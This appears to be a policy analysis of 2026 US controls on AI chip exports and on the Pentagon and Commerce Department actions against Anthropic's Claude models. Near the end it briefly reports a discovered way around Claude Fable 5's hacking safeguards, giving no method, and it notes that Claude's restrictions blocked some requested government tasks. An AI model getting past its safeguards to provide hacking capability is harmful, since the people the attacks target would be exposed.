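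Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

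These figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost $4,000, far too little for an H200. Either the stockpile estimate is too high, or much of the stock is missing from that quarter's sales, perhaps because nobody has paid for it yet. The duty on the $2.4 billion would be $600 million if every chip had entered the United States at its full sale price, but the true amount is probably lower.

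### Revenue, dependence or security

Trump's account of the bargaining supports the simplest explanation, that the government wanted money. Harrell warned that such payments give agencies "perverse budgetary incentives" to approve dangerous exports. A sum of $600 million is tiny relative to the federal budget, but officials may have hoped for much more. If ten companies had each bought 100,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 per chip, the duty could have reached $6.25 billion. Still, a government interested mainly in revenue would not have capped the volume, and it would have had good reason to allow Blackwell sales too. Trump said in August 2025 that a weakened Blackwell might be negotiable, but the ban on direct exports of Blackwell to China was still in force in July 2026.

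Other officials defended the sales as a way to keep China using American technology. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia made the same case for the H20 in 2025, warning that America could lose its lead in AI as it had in 5G telecommunications. Huang repeated it to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) argues that America does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, provided that Americans get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. On this view, each Chinese developer who writes software for Nvidia's chips is one fewer customer for Chinese chipmakers,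 and Washington can threaten to cut off the supply.

This strategy works only if China buys the chips. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, complained that China was "rejecting" the H200 and had outwitted the United States, according to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. A 25% duty made the problem worse, since it raised the price of American chips or reduced Nvidia's profit on them. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, to train models, but should favour Chinese processors for running those models. China would then get American chips for the work where it most needs them, while its own chipmakers kept much of the remaining market.

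Beijing has not ended Chinese companies' dependence on Nvidia. By late October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, roughly triple the price of the previous autumn, according to AsiaOne. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that export rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. That is more than fourteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October. If American officials want to keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's technology, weaker chips may be helping more than the H200.

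The sales can also be defended as a security compromise, in which Washington releases an ageing chip, screens the buyers and withholds the best ones. The screening conditions and the Blackwell ban support this view. But the laboratory can only verify what a chip is, and once it reaches China, the buyer is responsible for keeping it from military users. American officials have limited means of checking. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that private Chinese companies buy chips for uses that ultimately help their country's military. His AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to notify Congress 30 days before licensing such exports, much as it does for arms sales. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress to reverse the policy altogether.

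Critics in both parties objected to the government taking payment for the licences, as well as to the sales themselves. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, warned in 2025 against giving the government an incentive to license technology that would improve China's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that if the sales endanger security, the government should ban them instead of earning money from them. His argument is strong, because a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to an army, and if the chip is harmless, there is no security reason to charge for it.

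The dispute had sharpened by the time Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. His testimony followed reports that smugglers were diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going there, "that door must be slammed shut". Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asking why the government had let Huang increase Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. Huang replied that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. He also believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China.

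The order of events suggests that bargaining shaped the policy more than any new assessment of risk. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, agreed to allow sales again during trade talks in July and attached a price in August. It approved the H200 after a summit and months of lobbying. Most likely, officials who wanted China to keep buying accepted a limit on how powerful the chips could be, and the president charged for allowing the sales.

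### The licences and the five questions

BIS formally decides each application together with other agencies, but the president set the main terms after talks with the head of a foreign government and the head of the company that stood to gain most. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler also pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Nvidia gains sales, the Treasury collects duty, and American chip users get priority in supply.

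The criteria in the January rule are far more transparent than those of the 15% arrangement. The rule sets exact thresholds and lists every certificate an exporter needs, but it does not specify how officials choose among applications that meet all the conditions. BIS issued the rule without inviting public comment, as the statute allows.

Trump offered the same permission to AMD, Intel and other American companies with comparable chips, which partly answers Kendler's fear of a process "that may not be equitable for all companies". The tariff treats companies less evenly. A chip with a TPP of 19,000 could qualify for a licence but would fall between the tariff's two windows, so its maker would owe no duty. The exemption for American data centres covers only those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work, so smaller operators have to qualify for a different exemption. Outsiders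 know that about ten Chinese buyers have approval but cannot tell whether others with equally good safeguards applied and were refused.

BIS must tell an exporter why it refused a licence, and the exporter can appeal to the under secretary, Kessler himself. The statute exempts these decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies. A Chinese company that wants the chips has even less recourse, because the applicant is normally the exporter.

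Disclosure about the licences is patchy. The statute provides for a report, at least for some licences, that names each applicant and describes the item, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces customs and trade law. The public learned the names of approved Chinese buyers from Reuters and the value of the sales from Nvidia's earnings call. A list of refusals, with reasons, would show better than the buyers' names or the sales figures whether BIS applies its security conditions strictly.

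## American control and promotion of AI chip sales to other countries

The US government wants most countries other than China to buy American AI chips but not pass them on to China. Since January 2025 it has tried a worldwide formula, separate deals with Gulf states, a government sales programme and a new set of licences.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into three groups.

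| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | 18 countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea | No national cap |
| Most of the world | More than 100 countries, including Poland, Israel, India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates | National caps, with separate allowances for approved data-centre companies |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and others | Licences, which officials expected to refuse |

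Each country in the middle group could import about 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Buyers of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not need a licence.

Data-centre companies could apply for an authorisation that exempted them from the national caps. Companies headquartered in the United States or its closest partners could seek a "universal" authorisation, which Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes as a single permission to build data centres anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. Companies headquartered elsewhere could seek only a "national" authorisation, which covered specified locations.

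A company with universal status could put at most 25% of its AI compute in countries other than the United States and its closest partners, and at most 7% in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the 50,000 that all Malaysian buyers together could get without special approval. A Japanese company of the same size could have done so too, but American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

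Allies objected to the ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and the European Commission said Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Chip companies also protested. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's compliance deadlines, that it planned to rescind and replace the rule.

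The Commerce Department formally rescinded the old rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after announcing in a press release that it would. It had sent a replacement to White House reviewers in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) recorded. Meanwhile the old rule was still legally in effect, but officials did not enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors whether the press release was itself a rule, which Congress would have had the right to review. Exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied, and in May 2026 BIS had to confirm that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies still needed a licence wherever they were sent, as the lawyer Wise (2026) explains.

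The Diffusion Rule treated countries unequally, but its limits were public. A Polish university could look up how much Poland was allowed to import and compare that with Germany's position. After May 2025, a government that wanted a large number of chips had more to gain by negotiating with Washington.

### Chips for the Gulf

The largest negotiations were in the Gulf. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, more than two and a half times what OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of that year. The official announcements did not specify a number of chips, but news reports described a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies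 operating there.

The White House said that in return the Emirates would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and would bring their security rules closer to American ones.

The Commerce Department later authorised much smaller quantities. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of G42's reported annual share. Microsoft had received licences for its own Emirati data centres two months earlier.

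Reserving most of the chips for American operators has a security purpose, because the operator controls who can use them. It also gives American cloud companies most of a new market. The investment condition is harder to defend on security grounds. An Emirati data centre in Texas does nothing to keep a chip in Abu Dhabi out of Chinese hands. A poorer country with equally good safeguards could not make the same offer.

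### Selling a complete American package

The American AI Exports Program is more open about its purpose. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to put together packages that American officials would then promote to foreign buyers. (The International Trade Administration is the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports.) A "full-stack" package has to cover five layers:

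1. chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

An "anchor member" leads each group and submits its proposal. The anchor member must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent. Foreign companies may join, but nobody from China or another "country of concern" may take part, even as a subcontractor. The owner of the AI model must normally be at least 51% American-owned. A group may use a foreign open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) if an American-owned company adapts, secures and supports it. The department will not accept an open-weight model from a Chinese developer.

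For hardware, officials presume that a package has enough American content if American manufacturing accounts for at least 51% of its value. Many packages may fall below this threshold because TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan. Officials can still approve a package that falls short or reject one that meets the threshold.

The programme also has a category of foreign members called "National Champion Enterprises", which can, in exceptional cases, supply most of the hardware, or the AI models, in a package for their own country. For example, a group could offer South Korea a package built around a Korean company's model, but it could not use the same exception to sell that package in Vietnam. A foreign government can therefore use its national champion's products at home while American companies supply the rest of the package, and the American government does not help the champion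 compete with those companies in other countries.

The department decides whether each proposal is in the national interest, considering the aims of the president's export order, security risks and cybersecurity standards. It may weigh these factors differently for each proposal, and it does not score or rank them. It has set no limit on the number of winners. Unsuccessful applicants receive a notice and may submit a revised proposal, but the call does not mention an appeal.

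A successful group may receive introductions to foreign governments and diplomatic support for its bids. Officials may also give its export licence applications priority and refer it to federal lenders ahead of others. Applicants can ask for loans, guarantees, equity investment or insurance against political risk, though the department does not promise this or any of the other support.

The Department of Commerce had received 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and the commerce secretary would make the final decisions. The department had aimed to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, so the last decisions were due in September. Its *AI Consortia* web page describes the menu of packages that officials will show to foreign buyers, but does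 not name any.

### When one department both promotes and licenses

The Commerce Department has responsibilities that can conflict. Its International Trade Administration promotes American AI abroad, while its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which sales to license. Both agencies report to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, the department also enforces export rules and investigates breaches.

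There are sensible reasons to connect the control and promotion of chip sales. Licensing officials know which foreign buyers have caused trouble and can warn their colleagues early in a sale. Applicants to the programme must describe their compliance arrangements, security measures and any sensitive destinations. A package that officials have already examined may deserve a faster review because less is left to check. Other departments, including State, War and Energy, also advise on which packages to designate.

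The secretary may declare a package to be in the national interest, and diplomats may recommend it to a foreign minister, before BIS finds that the buyer has a doubtful subsidiary. BIS staff would then have to tell the secretary to block a sale he chose to promote. They may still do it, but they will need stronger evidence than if nobody in the department had endorsed the exporter.

Giving designated groups priority also disadvantages other exporters. If officials can review ten applications a week and designated groups submit eight, all other exporters share the remaining two places. Their customers would wait longer, which is harmful in a market growing this fast.

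The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate body. An independent licensing agency for chips would spare the commerce secretary this conflict, although the president would still have authority over the promoters and could put pressure on the agency. A smaller reform would be to publish how long BIS takes to decide applications from designated groups and from other exporters with similar customers, and how often it refuses each. If designated groups got faster answers but were refused just as often, the programme would mainly be saving them time.

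### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued the most recent controls, but its press release said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen such an arrangement.

Lutnick was under pressure after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The White House may therefore have wanted other officials to draft the rule. It published the rule on the day Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings. The rule may also have served as a bargaining position, but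 rented and smuggled compute was a large enough problem to give officials reason to act anyway.

Its first part, on renting, now requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. An H200 has about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times that much computing power.

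The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources and work as a whole. Suppose an operator has two sites in Malaysia, each with 500 H200s for Chinese customers. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the operator links them, their combined 15.8 million TPP requires a licence. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites, but it would struggle to train one large model on them, because the sites would have to work together.

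The rule also requires a licence for a later change of use, such as taking on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain one. BIS considers applications case by case. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it sees less danger in them. Morrison Foerster warn that the rule contains "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese users, so some operators may face questions about business they thought was lawful.

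According to Stan, the second part requires a licence for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but exempts American buyers if monthly reports are filed. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

A third part, which received less attention, affects companies in these countries that want to design their own chips. Chip factories have to presume that an advanced chip is meant for an AI data centre, and therefore subject to strict controls, unless someone shows otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security has now removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. It wants to stop companies from using factories in third countries to make chips that the United States would not let them buy. An honest Singaporean start-up designing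 an alternative to Nvidia's chips would face the same obstacle.

BIS put all of this into force without first asking for public comments. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

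Malaysia has a great deal to lose from US controls on AI chips. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data-centre and cloud projects brought in RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The threat of controls did damage before the rule appeared. Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) quotes bankers as saying that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled.

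Malaysia's government chose to cooperate. Two days after Washington announced the rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data-centre operators should comply. His ministry planned to notify all 117 approved projects once it had the official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The government was also investigating alleged re-exports of chips. But The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that it asked Washington to explain how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties.

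By 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had specified that Malaysia accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysia gives up little by accepting the part about American companies, because American buyers are exempt from the new country licence. Anwar objected to the unequal treatment of other investors, but the US government can enforce the rule without his consent by acting against the companies that supply the chips.

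Singapore's government defended the country as a trusted business hub and said that it did not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to break other countries' laws, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. The government was also discussing the details with American officials.

Both governments had reason to be careful, because BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status under American export controls. That warning alone gives a country that has built an industry on American chips a strong reason to cooperate. Malaysia had already said it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling before the rule came out.

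### Does the headquarters exemption protect security?

The security case for the exemption is that American companies are subject to American courts and have much to lose. A shell company in another country may have few assets and can close if it is investigated. BIS has limited staff, so it could reasonably focus on buyers it cannot easily punish.

This argument is much weaker against a large Japanese or German cloud company with its own American customers and assets to lose. The Diffusion Rule had allowed such companies to apply for the same universal authorisation as their American competitors and, if officials approved them, to build in Malaysia on the same terms.

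| Headquarters of a company building in Malaysia | Under the Diffusion Rule, as written | Under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Could seek universal authorisation | No country licence, with reports to BIS |
| Japan or Germany | Could seek universal authorisation | Needs a licence |
| Malaysia | Could seek national authorisation, or a licence within the national cap | Needs a licence |

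The earlier rule shows that BIS knew how to vet trusted foreign companies and had been willing to do it. BIS accepted that a Japanese parent company could be safe enough. The administration may have decided that vetting was slow or unreliable, or that smuggling had worsened since January 2025. But those would also be reasons to vet American buyers more closely, so they do not explain why the administration no longer gives any weight to headquarters in an allied country.

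The rule's other main control makes the exemption look less necessary. The 12-million threshold for Chinese customers also applies to American data-centre owners, so Amazon would need permission to rent 1,000 H200s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer of AI models, just as a Japanese company would. In applying the threshold, BIS looks at what the operator does with the chips. Because this control covers remote access, the country licences mainly guard against chips physically leaving a data centre or never reaching it. Inspections and serial-number checks can detect either problem, whoever owns the building.

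The exemption also increases the value of the export programme. Before November, a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent could generally obtain Nvidia chips without an American licence. Now it needs one, and a designated American group can offer priority for its application, which a Malaysian company building its own data centre with a French partner does not get. Nobody has shown that officials planned this, but it lets the Commerce Department make its sales offer more attractive by tightening controls.

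Supporters of the rule do not always separate the two aims. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for keeping chips from "ill-intentioned hands" and helping to protect America's lead in AI. These aims largely coincide for China but not for Japan, since a Japanese cloud company's growth in Malaysia may reduce an American company's market share without helping the Chinese army.

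The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants, in six investigations, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, but they do not say how many of the chips went through American buyers. If most of the smugglers were small intermediaries, BIS would have a reason to check small intermediaries, including American ones.

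### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the best-known firm suspected of passing AI chips to China. Its chief executive, Alice Huang, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and Johnson writes that some of the chips may have reached China. The new country licences would catch this kind of buyer. The case also raises doubts about how closely Washington supervises American companies.

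According to the two departments' joint statement, Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

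The *New York Times* reported on 9 November 2026 that Commerce investigators were months into their work when it stopped suddenly after Nvidia intervened, according to Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), from the little-known outlet YAC News, reports that Nvidia's lawyer telephoned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. If the report is correct, investigators then had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The department had not said who gave the order.

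Prosecutors often ask another agency to step back so that it does not interfere with a criminal case, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the halt to such a request. As of 11 November, prosecutors had reportedly charged neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia. The joint statement broadly supports this explanation and includes a promise to correct "inaccurate information" in the press. But it does not mention a call from Nvidia's lawyer, or say whether Commerce restricted its investigators before the Justice Department took over. Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with officials affected the inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

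Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed is consistent with Jensen Huang's testimony to the Senate that Nvidia had not knowingly supplied smugglers. But Nvidia acted a month after investigators asked for its records, so it may have been responding to the investigation.

The headquarters exemption assumes that American companies are easier to supervise because American officials can reach them. But the companies' lawyers and lobbyists also have access to those officials. If Nvidia's call led BIS to restrict its own investigators, that access allowed the company to weaken supervision. If the Justice Department had already asked Commerce to step aside, the call may have made no difference. The dates of the call, the Justice Department's request and the order to the investigators would show which explanation is more likely.

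## Washington's 2026 decisions on who may use frontier models

The US government restricted the use of American frontier models twice in 2026, and both times the models were made by Anthropic. In February, after a dispute over contract terms, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's Claude models, and the Pentagon moved to declare Anthropic a security risk. In June, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models.

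### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had passed 18 months of vetting for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI systems attack people without human control. These limits were purely contractual, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

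In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI.

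Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation is for suppliers that endanger national security and the act is for suppliers the country cannot do without.

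Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The written justification came later, in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, dated 2 March. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

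OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised its concerns. Whether the Pentagon treated the two companies differently depends on the exact wording of OpenAI's contract. If it ruled out the same two uses, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for asking for terms that it gave a rival, but if it allowed every lawful use, OpenAI accepted a demand that Anthropic had refused.

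### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, data extraction or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system |
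| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Reason the court found for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair hearing beforehand and gone beyond what the 2010 law allowed. Important evidence included Michael's memo, which attributed the rising risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had recorded no supply chain concern before the dispute became public.

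The Pentagon also changed its account of the danger. It first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, so the Pentagon argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's model.

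The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent and that a supplier can "deny" the use of a system merely by declining to allow it, so an open contractual restriction can count as a supply chain risk.

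Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for saboteurs who work by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, stresses her warning about other contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Under the majority's reading, a company becomes a risk once it is willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

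The judges also saw some of the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Lin found that in one such incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves a say over lawful military uses, as Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to telephone them for an exception to one of the limits. A commander cannot wait for that call, which is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But it doesn't explain why a company that sells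 boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority for that wider ban, which is the strongest sign that he wanted to punish Anthropic as well as replace it.

Lin struck down the wider ban and the designation under the 2010 law, and stopped the main agencies involved from carrying out Trump's order. The agencies may still lawfully choose other suppliers. Michael responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law.

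That designation still stands. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

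### The order of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards against misuse, and gave a limited group of users Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards. On 12 June 2026, soon after their release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either one. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

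Anthropic received it at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and switched both models off for everyone. The company could not block only foreigners at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer's address does not reveal the nationality of the person typing. Many requests also come from other software, such as sales platforms and coding tools, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. An American company with one Canadian programmer could have broken the rule without knowing it.

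The letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and from other companies, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow. The company said that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor, already known software flaws, and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It added that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so the same standard would halt almost every new release. Press reports cited by Mayer Brown describe a more serious weakness, a method that unlocked the model's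 unrestricted hacking abilities.

The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. European leaders have worried about depending on American technology, and the order showed how quickly they could lose access to it, even though Washington's complaint was with the supplier.

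Lutnick eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos. About 100 American organisations, which Anthropic described as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, regained access to the model. Fable remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards. That makes sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than the safeguards. But because the exemption came in a letter, a water company left off the list would have had no rule to check.

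On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW. It had also added safeguards against the reported weakness. Lutnick wrote that his department had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the conditions as what Anthropic had to accept to get back online. They are broad enough that a future official could easily accuse Anthropic of breaking them.

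### Remote use as an export

Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which Washington used export controls against a particular frontier model. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who obtains them can run the model independently. The June letter covered use of the model even when the weights did not move. When someone abroad asks Claude a question, for example, the model runs in a data centre and only the answer reaches the user.

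That contradicted the Commerce Department's own advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export control bureau, BIS, had published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote use and would be unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

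The letter cited two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner in every country.

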